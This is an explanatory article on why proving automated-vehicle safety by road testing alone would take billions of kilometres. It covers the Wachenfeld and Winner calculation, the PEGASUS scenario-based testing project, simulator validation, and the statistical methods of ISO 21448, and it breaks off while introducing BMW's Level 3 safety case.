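# Wachenfeld and Winner's Release Argument in the Debate over Scenario-Based Validation of Automated Driving

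## The calculation behind the release problem

Automated driving systems take over steering, braking and watching the road from the human driver. Before a carmaker can sell a vehicle with such a system, someone has to approve it for series production and public use, a decision engineers call release. Wachenfeld and Winner argue that a carmaker would have to drive billions of kilometres before the first sale to prove by test driving alone that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers.

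Hermann Winner was a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Walther Wachenfeld wrote a doctoral thesis with Winner as referee. Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues (2015) published the two engineers' chapter on the release of autonomous vehicles in German, in the open-access volume *Autonomes Fahren*, and the English edition followed (Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, 2016). Wachenfeld's thesis, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), repeats the argument with newer figures and develops it further. It traces the idea back to papers that Winner wrote with other colleagues from 2009 on, including one from 2011 with the word *Freigabefalle* ("release trap") in its title. The English chapter uses the term "approval trap" for the situation in which existing test methods make releasing an autonomous vehicle unaffordable.

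### Why a few test cases used to be enough

Carmakers have for years released driver assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance and emergency braking, without driving billions of kilometres. A human driver stays responsible or can override these systems, so the tests concentrate on controllability, meaning whether a driver can keep or regain control of the vehicle. Test drivers go through a set of example situations. If they master these, the carmaker infers that any other licensed driver will master the untested ones.

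The driving licence supports that inference, but its theory and practical exams contribute the least to it. German law also sets a minimum age and requires physical and mental fitness. The person taking the test has already spent years on the roads as a pedestrian, cyclist or passenger, has learned how other people behave, and has trained perception and movement since childhood. Wachenfeld and Winner knew of no method for testing these abilities in a machine. Without a human driver, success in the example situations no longer supports any conclusion about the rest.

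Another problem with road tests is that the test driver is not part of the finished product, and other road users may behave differently when they see someone behind the wheel. Aviation and rail do not offer a ready model either, because airliners still carry pilots and driverless trains run in a closed space under outside supervision, conditions that public roads lack.

### From accident statistics to billions of kilometres

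If nothing replaces the licence, the remaining option is distance-based testing, which estimates a system's accident rate from the kilometres it drives in ordinary traffic. That rate is compared with the record of human drivers. In Germany in 2012, people drove 709 billion km and the police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents, an average of one per 210 million km.

That is only an average, and a test drive can be lucky or unlucky. To work out how lucky, Wachenfeld and Winner use the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that occur independently of one another. The probability of exactly k accidents is

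P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

where λ, the expected number of accidents, equals the test distance divided by the vehicle's mean distance between accidents. Their example shows how misleading a short test can be. Two vehicles each drive 420 million km, twice the human interval. One is as safe as human drivers, so λ is 2; the other is twice as safe, so λ is 1. The safer vehicle still has a 37% chance of exactly one fatal accident, and the ordinary one has a 14% chance of none. Anyone who judged by the count could easily pick the wrong vehicle.

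A proper test has to make such luck unlikely. By the usual scientific convention, a vehicle no better than human drivers should have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the test allows no fatal accidents, this means e^(−λ) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3. The test must therefore cover three times the average distance between fatal accidents for human drivers, or about 630 million km.

This test requires less driving than others of its kind, but it is nearly useless to a carmaker because it also fails good vehicles. By construction, a vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers passes only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a vehicle must be about 4.3 times as safe as human drivers. The remedy is to allow some accidents and drive further. The formula gives the following figures for German motorways, where Wachenfeld and Winner put the human interval at 662 million km.

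| Fatal accidents allowed | Test distance in human intervals | Distance on motorways | Chance that a vehicle twice as safe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 billion km | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.1 billion km | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.2 billion km | 39% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 5.1 billion km | 46% |
| 4 | 9.2 | 6.1 billion km | 52% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 7.0 billion km | 57% |

Wachenfeld and Winner take the case with five accidents and round the test distance to ten times the average distance human drivers cover between fatal accidents. A vehicle about twice as safe as human drivers would have a roughly even chance of passing a test of this length, which is 2.1 billion km on all roads and 6.62 billion km on motorways. The motorway test is longer because people drive more safely there, so a machine must drive further to show that it can match them. The test is itself dangerous, since a vehicle twice as safe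 as human drivers would on average be involved in five fatal accidents during it.

Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million test kilometres before releasing its 2009 E-Class. The motorway requirement is more than 180 times that distance. Wachenfeld estimates that vehicles and drivers cost 2.65 euros per test kilometre, or about 5.6 billion euros in total for the general case and 17.5 billion for motorways. With the accident figures for 2013, the general requirement rises slightly, to 2.3 billion kilometres.

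### What the calculation takes for granted

The required test distance runs to billions of kilometres largely because Wachenfeld and Winner count fatal accidents, which they chose as the worst case for the proof. Accidents with injuries are far more common. On German motorways in 2013, Wachenfeld finds one for every 12.4 million km, against one fatal accident for every 592 million. A test that allowed no injury accident would take about 37 million km, roughly the distance Mercedes drove for the E-Class, and one with the more lenient factor of ten would take 124 million. But a good injury record would not rule out a bad fatality record, because automation might prevent severe accidents while adding minor ones, or the reverse. Wachenfeld therefore compares each severity separately. Injury figures for human drivers are also unreliable. Wachenfeld quotes American estimates that between 15% and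 60% of crashes go unreported.

The human benchmark is also a choice. Wachenfeld and Winner say that nothing compels society to demand a vehicle at least as safe as today's drivers. People accept motorcycles, for instance, although riders run a considerable extra risk for the pleasure of riding. A less strict benchmark would shorten the test. Drawing on British accident data, Wachenfeld models an inexperienced young driver as one fifth as safe as the average driver. With that driver as the benchmark, the test would still require about 420 million km instead of 2.1 billion.

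The Poisson formula requires a constant accident rate, so that only the distance driven matters and not where or when. On real roads, the rate varies with place and time. Wachenfeld answers that a sum of several Poisson processes is again a Poisson process, so the formula still holds as long as the test kilometres reproduce the mix of roads, weather and traffic in later use. This condition is demanding, and the headline figure of two billion kilometres doesn't reflect it. Driving that distance only in sunshine would prove little about safety in snow. The formula also requires accidents to be independent of one another, which Wachenfeld simply assumes. This assumption looks doubtful for a fleet with identical software, since the first icy morning of winter could expose the same fault in hundreds of cars at once. If accidents cluster, even an unsafe vehicle is more likely to go a long distance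 without one, so the test would have to be longer still.

These kilometres count only for the vehicle that drove them. Wachenfeld and Winner point out that changing the system would require driving the distance again, which matters more for systems that receive regular software updates.

The calculation depends most on the premise that the tester knows nothing about the vehicle beforehand. It uses only the distance driven and the number of accidents, and leaves out design analysis, component tests, simulation and the record of any earlier model. Developers do know more than this, but it is hard to say how much that knowledge is worth, and a developer who claims credit for it has to justify the claim by some other means. The argument therefore proves only that safety cannot feasibly be demonstrated before sale *if* accident counts from road tests are the only admissible evidence. It does not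 prove that other evidence would be sufficient.

Wachenfeld and Winner describe their calculation as a theoretical exercise with freely chosen assumptions, and use it to illustrate the problem and motivate a search for other methods. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND published a calculation in *Driving to Safety*. Wachenfeld reports that it takes a similar approach, reaches corresponding results and proposes similar action. This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the premises, because a similar approach relies on similar premises.

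### Three ways out, and what they cost

To escape the trap, Wachenfeld and Winner propose introducing automation in steps, reducing the number of test cases and using test tools other than real traffic. Each approach uses some of the knowledge that the calculation leaves out.

A carmaker that introduces automation in steps can reuse functions it has already released and gradually add higher speeds, more kinds of road and less supervision. A developer would start with motorway traffic jams, which are slow and involve few kinds of road user, but a statistician would start where human drivers perform worst, because a shorter interval between human drivers' accidents allows a shorter test. Even a small step adds a new function that needs its own proof of safety.

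To reduce the number of test cases, developers can collect critical situations from field drives, combine influencing factors systematically, or let an optimisation program search a simulation for the conditions in which the system performs worst. Developers who select critical situations assume that a vehicle that copes with them will also cope with harmless ones. Wachenfeld and Winner warn that omitting any case risks making the tests unrepresentative, and that nobody had yet found a valid measure of how critical a situation is. The larger problem is that, even with a good selection, someone must still justify the step from passing these cases to being safe on the road, a step the driving licence used to cover.

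Other tools include test tracks, rigs that feed simulated surroundings to real components, and pure software simulation, which can run nonstop on as many computers as the developer can afford. All of them simplify the world, so their results count only once real driving has shown that the simplifications do not matter for the function under test. Formal methods have the same weakness, because a mathematical proof that a robot never collides holds only as long as the robot and its surroundings fit the model. Wachenfeld and Winner therefore do not expect road tests to disappear.

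Wachenfeld is more sceptical about simulation in the thesis than in the chapter. He had seen no proof that a simulation saves more driving than it takes to validate, at least for the first generation of vehicles. Simulation might help later generations a good deal. Carmakers already benefit from it with electronic stability control, where regulators accept simulation for variants of a vehicle that has passed physical tests. Wachenfeld leaves the work on test cases to projects such as PEGASUS, which is publicly funded and German, and concludes that the first automated vehicles will reach the market without scientific proof that they are as safe as human drivers.

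Their opponents will have no proof either. If the tester accepts a 1% risk of error, by Wachenfeld's figures a vehicle that has had two fatal accidents can be judged safer than human drivers only if it has driven at least 8.4 human intervals, and less safe only if it has driven less than 0.15 of one. With the 2012 interval, neither judgment is possible at distances between about 31 million and 1.8 billion km.

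Wachenfeld concludes that automated vehicles have to be introduced while their safety is still uncertain, with a limit on the total distance they may drive each year. Regulators or carmakers would set the limit so that, even on a pessimistic estimate of the vehicles' safety, fatal accidents stay below a number that society tolerates. As the vehicles accumulate kilometres without too many accidents, the pessimistic estimate improves and the limit rises.

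Wachenfeld simulated this for a hypothetical motorway system 1.34 times as safe as the average driver. When 39 fatal accidents a year were tolerated, which is about how much the German motorway figures normally scatter around their trend, the system was proven safer in the fourth year of use. With three tolerated, it was not proven safer within thirty years. With none, fewer than 2,000 vehicles were on the road after thirty years. The simulation makes the generous assumption that neither the vehicles nor the traffic around them change. The missing kilometres also still have to be driven, by customers after release instead of test drivers before it. Wachenfeld leaves it to the people exposed to the risk to decide how many deaths to tolerate in the meantime.

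## Can scenarios and simulation replace distance?

The PEGASUS project aimed to find a way to release automated vehicles without first driving billions of kilometres. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with a budget of 34.5 million euros, and its 17 partners included Volkswagen, BMW, Bosch and the Technical University of Darmstadt. They worked on one example, a "highway chauffeur" that drives by itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes and follows traffic through jams, while a human stays ready to take over. The example excluded construction sites, motorway entrances and exits, and extreme weather.

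### How PEGASUS used the argument

The partners cited Wachenfeld and Winner's chapter and an earlier conference talk by Winner for the distance needed to prove safety by driving. It would be almost 10 billion km based on fatal accidents, or several hundred million based on accidents with injuries. They judged this too expensive and too slow for a car's development cycle, and decided to do as much testing as possible in simulation. Later papers on scenario-based testing, which means testing a system in selected traffic situations, often argue for their method in the same way. The calculation justifies looking for an alternative, but does not show that simulation or scenario-based testing is sufficient.

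Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, presented the project's results for TÜV SÜD, a German testing company and PEGASUS partner, and recalculated the distance. As in the original calculation, the test is ten times the average distance human drivers cover between fatal accidents. On motorways that average is 614 million km, so the test is 6.14 billion km. Steininger describes the target as halving the risk of human drivers with 95% confidence, but passing shows only that a vehicle is no worse than human drivers. Steininger leaves out Wachenfeld and Winner's 50% chance of passing, which assumes the halved risk. To demonstrate a halved risk at that confidence over 6.14 billion km, a vehicle could have at most one fatal accident. By the Poisson formula, a vehicle exactly twice as safe as human drivers would have that few about 4% of the time.

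Steininger concludes, as Wachenfeld did, that nobody can give valid statistical proof of safety before the system goes on sale. Yet in the same presentation, Steininger credits the PEGASUS test concept with ensuring that its example system drives at least as well as a human. The two statements are compatible only if "ensuring" means something weaker than statistical proof, such as the judgment of engineers who have watched the system pass many difficult tests.

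### From a traffic jam to a test case

PEGASUS describes traffic situations at three levels of detail, and Steininger illustrates them with a traffic jam. A functional scenario is a description in words: on a three-lane motorway, in a curve with a 100 km/h limit, the automated car approaches a slow-moving jam in the middle lane, in summer rain. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range, and only then can anyone run it as a test. The example has ten parameters, including these six:

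| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 2 to 4 m | 3 m |
| Curve radius | 0.6 to 0.9 km | 0.7 km |
| Speed of the jam | 0 to 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Distance of the automated car | 50 to 300 m | 200 m |
| Speed of the automated car | 80 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Rainfall | 0.1 to 10 mm/h | 2 mm/h |

The simulation covers all the logical scenarios. A program varies their parameters, searches for collisions and other safety violations, and tries to find the boundaries of the parameter region where they occur. Engineers then repeat selected cases on a test track and compare the results with the simulation. They also drive on public roads, following guidelines for the route, weather and time of day, but the situations they meet are not drawn from the list of scenarios. These drives are meant to reveal unexpected situations, which the engineers record and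 replay in simulation.

Bosch used part of its work in the project to look for weaknesses in this method. The scenarios come partly from accident databases, which show where human drivers fail. In *PEGASUS*, the company's final report, Speh, Brade and colleagues point out that an error in reconstructing an accident can make the scenario simpler than the real event, so that a system passes without showing that it would have avoided the accident. Accident records also omit situations that people handle easily and machines do not, so engineers have to identify these by analysis. The scenario database helps only indirectly with conditions that nobody has thought of, when someone happens to select or vary a scenario that provokes one. Speh and colleagues also had to correct a misunderstanding among the partners about the project's safety argument, which gives reasons for trusting the method but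 does not show that any system tested with it is safe.

### How many tests are enough

Nobody can run every concrete scenario. With only ten values for each of its ten parameters, the traffic jam yields 10 billion combinations. At one minute per simulated run, a single computer would need about 19,000 years. Even then, neighbouring values for the car's speed would lie more than 5 km/h apart, and the tests could miss a fault that occurs only between them. Finer steps and further parameters, such as the position of the sun, quickly increase the number of combinations. A set of nine motorway scenarios can reach around 10^31.

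Testers therefore aim for partial coverage, testing some share of a defined set of scenarios or parameter values. One common rule is that every combination of values for any three parameters must appear in at least one test. For the traffic jam, this takes at least 1,000 tests. They would catch a fault that needs heavy rain, a tight curve and a high speed at once, but could miss one that also needs a narrow lane. In error reports from other kinds of software, no failure needed more than six conditions together. Covering every combination of values for any six parameters would take at least a million tests. When PEGASUS ended, there was no comparable figure for how many conditions a failure in automated driving might need.

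Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, converted the test distance required by the original argument into an equivalent number of scenarios and compared it with the number developers could feasibly simulate. The required number was about ten times the feasible number. They hoped that other ways of saving effort would close the gap. One candidate is to test perception, prediction and planning separately, which can reduce the number of tests by a factor of 20 or more if tests of the parts can replace tests of the whole system. They also considered representative scenario catalogues and good enough sensor simulations to be unsolved problems. Because their required number of scenarios is derived from the test distance, it depends on the same premises as the original argument.

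Fewer tests might be enough if developers can make assumptions about how the system behaves between them. Hungar (2020), in *A Concept of Scenario Space Exploration with Criticality Coverage Guarantees*, accepts that simulation reaches only a tiny fraction of the concrete cases, but argues that a selection can suffice under such assumptions. In a proposal from the University of Michigan, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a vehicle that passes one test will very probably pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly as the situation gets riskier. In their example of another car cutting in, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero. This lets a limited number of tests certify a whole scenario, but most of the certainty then comes from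 the assumption. The assumption is plausible for braking distances, but much less so for software that recognises objects in camera images, where a slight change in the picture can change the result.

All these methods also need a list of scenarios to start from. Wagner, Groh and colleagues, in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, write that nobody can yet derive a set of requirements covering all possible traffic scenarios. A developer who collects scenarios from real traffic faces the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to own every picture in a series. With 100 equally common pictures, the average is about 519 packets. Some traffic situations are far rarer than others, and the rarest determine how far a fleet must drive. To have a 95% chance of meeting a situation that occurs once every 200 million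 km, a fleet has to drive about 600 million km, for the same reason that Wachenfeld and Winner's accident-free test takes three times the average distance between human drivers' accidents. Ordinary cars with sensors can do this driving, and nobody has to repeat it after a software update, so collecting scenarios is cheaper than test driving. However, the developer doesn't know how many different situations there are to collect.

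### Why a completed list gives no accident rate

Even a developer who has covered the entire list does not know how often the vehicle will crash. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain why. Coverage measures which situations the tests have included. The probability of failure in a randomly chosen situation on the road is

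θ = θ₁ · p₁ + θ₂ · p₂ + … + θₙ · pₙ

where θᵢ is the probability that the vehicle fails in logical scenario i, and pᵢ is the share of real driving situations that belong to it. The shares together form the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in real use. A list of scenarios does not contain it.

Suppose a vehicle fails in one of every ten encounters with an overturned lorry and in one of every thousand ordinary lane changes. If overturned lorries make up one in 100,000 situations and lane changes one in ten, the lane changes cause a hundred times as many failures. A developer who repairs only the lorry fault will barely change the accident rate. Zhao and colleagues recall an old finding that in large IBM software systems, more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers could repair many such faults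 without making the software noticeably more reliable.

The PEGASUS test concept includes an estimate of how often each logical scenario's parameter values occur, and Steininger notes that better knowledge of these frequencies would strengthen the argument. The frequencies have to come from observing traffic, and those of rare values take the longest to measure.

### When each method finds more faults

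Developers test partly to prove safety and partly to find faults they can repair. Zhao and colleagues show that scenario tests are not always better than test drives at finding faults, even though they concentrate on difficult situations. Their comparison uses the same number of tests for both methods and treats a test drive as a random sequence of situations drawn from real traffic. It assumes that the vehicle has a single fault, which developers repair completely if a test reveals it.

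In their main example, the fault occurs in only one logical scenario. Scenario testers divide their tests equally among all the logical scenarios on the list, while a test drive meets each as often as traffic supplies it. Take 10,000 tests, 100 logical scenarios, and a fault that appears in 1% of the cases within one of them:

| Share of the faulty scenario in real traffic | Scenario tests that reach it | Situations on the test drive that reach it | Chance that scenario tests find the fault | Chance that the test drive finds it |
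|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 20% | 100 | 2,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

Scenario testing does better than test driving when the faulty scenario's share is below the average, here 1%, and worse when it is above. If a fault is spread over all scenarios, as some perception errors are, scenario testing does better only if the testers pick cases that trigger it more often than ordinary traffic does.

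This comparison is unfair to scenario testing in one respect, because it assumes equal numbers rather than equal budgets, and a simulated test costs far less than driving the equivalent stretch of road. But common faults matter in practice. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test programme that looks only for extreme cases could miss the situations in which most crashes occur.

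### Testing rare situations on purpose

Scenario testers can stage a rare situation as often as they like. Their raw results then exaggerate the danger, since the tests contain far more near-collisions than real traffic does, but a technique called importance sampling can correct for this. Every result receives a weight, equal to the frequency of the situation in real traffic, P(x), divided by its frequency in the tests, q(x):

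estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ [P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · c(xᵢ)

where n is the number of tests and c is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If a dangerous cut-in makes up one in 10,000 real situations but half of the tests, each crash in it counts as 0.0002 of a crash. The estimate is correct on average, and with a good choice of q it takes far fewer tests than random sampling. Importance sampling thus supplies the accident rate that coverage alone cannot, as long as the tester knows P(x), which is again the operational profile.

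Liu and colleagues build a test on this idea. They simulate traffic that behaves like recorded human drivers, including errors such as overlooking a neighbouring car, and adjust how often these errors occur until the mix of simulated crash types matches real accident statistics. At critical moments, the program picks the vehicle most likely to collide with the automated car and makes it behave dangerously more often than a real driver would. The weights then correct for this exaggeration. The program identifies critical moments using a model of a human driver in place of the automated car. It therefore doesn't target situations that a human would handle but the automated car would not, so the test finds those failures only by chance.

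*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills examined. It crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver, and the tests revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. The method can clearly expose a poor system, but ordinary driving could also have exposed this one, since a vehicle that crashes about every 330 miles would very probably crash within its first thousand. The release problem concerns vehicles that may be as safe as human drivers. Estimates of their crash rates depend on much rarer events, which the simulated traffic would have to reproduce in the right proportions.

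Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ten ways of reducing test driving, including scenario-based testing and simulated fleet driving. They work at the Darmstadt institute from which Amersbach and Winner published their estimate. By their ratings, which they admit are subjective, every approach had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They think the main difficulty with importance sampling is choosing which situations to overrepresent when many parameters interact. They found no one who had applied it to road tests, where route, weather and traffic all vary at once.

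### Whether the simulation matches the road

Wachenfeld and Winner accepted simulation only if real driving first showed that its simplifications were harmless. In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance technology, argued that this condition is as hard to meet as the original one. Even if a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program perfectly, a new version of the program might occasionally do something odd that confuses nearby drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react as real ones would, the simulator misses the resulting accidents. A simulator validated for one version of the vehicle therefore may not be valid for the next.

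Zhao and colleagues make the problem measurable by separating two causes of the difference between a failure rate estimated in simulation and one estimated on the road. Sampling error arises because both estimates come from a limited number of runs, and it shrinks as runs are added. Simulator bias is the difference between the true failure rates in simulation and on the road, and more runs do not remove it.

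In their invented example, a car has near-misses in 17 of 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimated rates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get 83%. Doubling the simulated runs to 4,000, with 102 near-misses, raises the confidence to only 91%. The testers then improve the simulator, and the new result of 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs just meets the requirement.

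The example works because near-misses are common. Fatal accidents are so rare that a road sample of any practical size will usually contain none, and a simulator that also produces none will appear to agree with reality. A fleet as safe as German drivers in 2012 would have to cover about 3.6 billion km to observe 17 fatal accidents, more than in the general test that simulation was supposed to replace. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and propose combining the statistics with other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models and the simulator's development, but leave the method to future work. They also warn that a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing quite different failures; missing a real hazard is much worse for a developer than simulating one that does not exist.

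Regulators have taken up this broader kind of evidence. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle regulations, has issued guidelines for judging simulation credibility, or how far the evidence supports trusting a simulation for a given safety claim. An assessor considers what the tool can do, how accurately it reproduces reference data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, and how much training its users need. The tool must also suit the vehicle and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the automated system is designed to work. The manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical tests. This procedure can justify using a simulator for a particular purpose, such as testing how a car brakes when another cuts in, but it does not quantify how far the simulated accident rate may be from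 the real one.

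## Unknown hazardous scenarios and approval: ISO 21448 and UN Regulation 157

Even a credible simulation tests only the situations someone has put into it. Under the international standard ISO 21448, developers therefore assess dangers they have not yet identified as well as those they have. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. The sensors may misread the surroundings, or the engineers may have forgotten a situation when they specified the system. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and programming errors.

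In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze (2023) gives the example of a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The automated car behind it does not recognise the ice as a danger and keeps its normal distance, so a sheet that slides off can hit the car. In ISO 21448's terms, the ice is a triggering condition and the failure to drop back is a hazardous behaviour.

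The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The scenario of ice on a lorry's roof belongs to Area 3 until an engineer identifies it, which moves it to Area 2. It moves to Area 1 once the car reliably drops back from the lorry. Before release, the developer has to show that the residual risk from Areas 2 and 3, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is acceptable. After release, the developer has to monitor the cars in use and check whether its estimate of that risk was right.

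### Why a list cannot bound the risk outside it

A vehicle's accident rate is the sum of its rate in listed scenarios and its rate in unlisted ones. Scenario tests measure only the first, so a developer can bring the rate in listed scenarios close to zero and still have no upper limit for the rate in unlisted ones.

The risk from unlisted situations can be large even if each situation is extremely rare. If a vehicle has 1,000 unlisted weaknesses and each causes a fatal accident once every 100 billion km, together they cause one every 100 million km, about twice the rate of German drivers in 2012. A fleet that drives 100 million km will on average have one such accident, and repairing the weakness that caused it removes a thousandth of this risk.

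Ordinary driving includes unlisted situations at their natural frequency, without anyone having to identify them first. If a fleet covers a distance d without an accident, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the total accident rate, from listed and unlisted situations together, is below 3/d. ISO 21448 accordingly recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods for Area 3. The distance requirement that scenario-based testing was meant to avoid therefore still applies to unknown scenarios.

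### From acceptable risk to a test distance

The developer first sets an acceptance criterion, the level of residual risk that counts as acceptable. ISO 21448 lists four principles for choosing one. The first is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the second is to keep it to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group. The third requires the new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces, and the fourth requires a positive risk balance, meaning the system prevents more harm than it adds. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) presents all four as ensuring that an automated function is no riskier than a competent driver or the existing system, but only the last two involve that comparison.

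The required test distance depends heavily on this choice. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, derive a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from the natural death rate, assuming 400 hours of driving a year. The safety consultancy exida, in Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality*, puts the actual rate on German motorways at 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At 100 km/h, demonstrating the first figure with 95% confidence would take about 12 billion km without a fatality, and demonstrating the second would take about 2.1 billion km.

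To turn the acceptance criterion into a test, the developer sets a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event. Annex C of the standard, which offers guidance and is not binding, calculates it as

test distance = −ln(1 − confidence) / accepted event rate

With 95% confidence, the numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3. This is the same calculation as in Wachenfeld and Winner's test without accidents. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, but its example uses 67%, according to Betschinske and colleagues. At that level, the required test distance is only 1.1 times the accepted average distance between events, and a system exactly at the limit of acceptability has a one in three chance of passing.

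Betschinske and colleagues trace the formula to a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on testing safety-critical software, published nearly two decades before the Darmstadt chapter. The standard and the chapter therefore agree because they use a common statistical method, and their agreement is not evidence that one relied on the other.

### The emergency braking example

The annex applies this method to automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision seems imminent. The hazardous behaviour is needless braking, because the car behind may hit the braking car. In the example, the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

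Suppose, using invented round figures, that a country's drivers cover 500 billion km a year and cause 100,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 5 million km. A test with 95% confidence then requires 15 million km without needless braking, and one with 67% confidence requires 5.5 million. If the developer adds a safety factor of two, both distances double. The system fails if it brakes needlessly even once. The developer cannot simply drive further to make up for it, because every extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck.

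The comparison is strict in that most needless braking does not end in a collision. However, emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so the criterion may allow more new collisions than the braking prevents.

Carmakers can drive such distances, and Mercedes drove more for the 2009 E-Class. The distances are short because rear-end collisions are far more common than deaths and because a human driver still handles everything else. At Level 3, the system drives and the human may look away but must take over on request. A draft of a related specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as the best Level 2 systems, which a human must constantly supervise. Betschinske and colleagues object that the same derivation gives distances too long to drive at higher levels of automation. A Level 3 system tested over the same distance as a Level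 2 system therefore needs further evidence to provide the same statistical assurance.

### Splitting harm into more frequent events

Annex C also offers a way to shorten the test. Needless braking causes harm only if another car is close behind, its driver cannot react in time and the collision is severe enough. The accepted rate of harm is therefore

A = R · P(E) · P(C) · P(S)

where R is the accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour, P(E) the probability that the situation is dangerous when it occurs, P(C) the probability that nobody can then avoid the collision, and P(S) the probability that the collision causes the harm in question. Suppose that society accepts one serious injury per 500 million km, and that the three probabilities are 10%, 20% and 5%. Their product is one in a thousand, so the system may brake needlessly once every 500,000 km. The test shrinks from 1.5 billion km to 1.5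 million.

The reliability of the shorter test depends on the accuracy of the three probabilities. Multiplying them in this way assumes that each depends only on the step before it. If spray from wet roads makes the system brake needlessly and also lengthens the braking distance of the car behind, an average over all weather understates the danger. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, also point out that several behaviours can cause the same harm and that the annex does not add up their contributions. Ten behaviours that each use the full allowance would together cause ten times the accepted harm.

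The annex treats the probabilities as known from field data. But an automated car influences the situations it gets into, for instance by the distance it keeps, so figures from human drivers or an earlier model may not apply. Putze compares three sources of data: recorded traffic, test tracks and simulation. Tracks and simulation can show how a car reacts to ice on a lorry, but none of the three shows how often the triggering condition occurs.

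Developers can also estimate the rate of a hazardous behaviour in two parts. For example, an emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it wrongly predicts a collision, and these wrong predictions are more common than the braking they sometimes cause. The developer estimates how often wrong predictions occur and what fraction of them lead to braking, then multiplies the two. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95% confidence. The second estimate still needs a lot of data, and using one from an older car is valid only if the new car makes similar mistakes.

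### Ten ways to drive less

The review by Betschinske and colleagues, which the supplier Continental funded, covers these methods and others. The table lists all ten with a main weakness of each. Betschinske and colleagues say the fourth is a weaker requirement and does not formally count as a method.

| Way to reduce test driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Split the accepted harm | Steps may depend on one another |
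| Split the hazardous behaviour | Probabilities may change with the system |
| Test redundant channels separately | Channels may fail together |
| Accept lower confidence | More unsafe systems pass |
| Check results continuously during the test | Rarely shortens the minimum distance |
| Include prior knowledge statistically | No agreed way to measure its worth |
| Choose demanding routes | No tested way to correct the results |
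| Extrapolate from near-misses | Depends on how one measures a near-miss |
| Replay recorded drives | New sensors would have recorded something else |
| Test selected scenarios | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. With continuous checking and a 1% risk of passing an unsafe system, a test can be shorter than the shortest conventional one only if the developer accepts that a good system will fail about 92% of the time. Continuous checking is useful mainly because the test can continue after a hazardous event instead of starting again.

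Extrapolation from near-misses looks more promising. Researchers record how close a car comes to a collision in ordinary traffic and fit a statistical curve to the most extreme values. In studies the review cites, this gave collision rates consistent with accident statistics after much less driving. However, the estimates varied considerably with the measure of closeness. The method also assumes that collisions follow the same pattern as near-misses, but a car that fails to detect an obstacle may hit it without any near-misses beforehand.

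### How BMW argued for its first Level 3 system

BMW obtained approval for the Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, without first driving billions of kilometres. Werling and colleagues, who include a BMW engineer, describe the system's safety case. They cite Wachenfeld and Winner for the approval trap, which they attribute to treating the finished car as a black box and counting its failures. They instead measure the parts and calculate the risk of the whole. They warn that their examples sacrifice realism for clarity, so the following figures illustrate the method, not the actual car.

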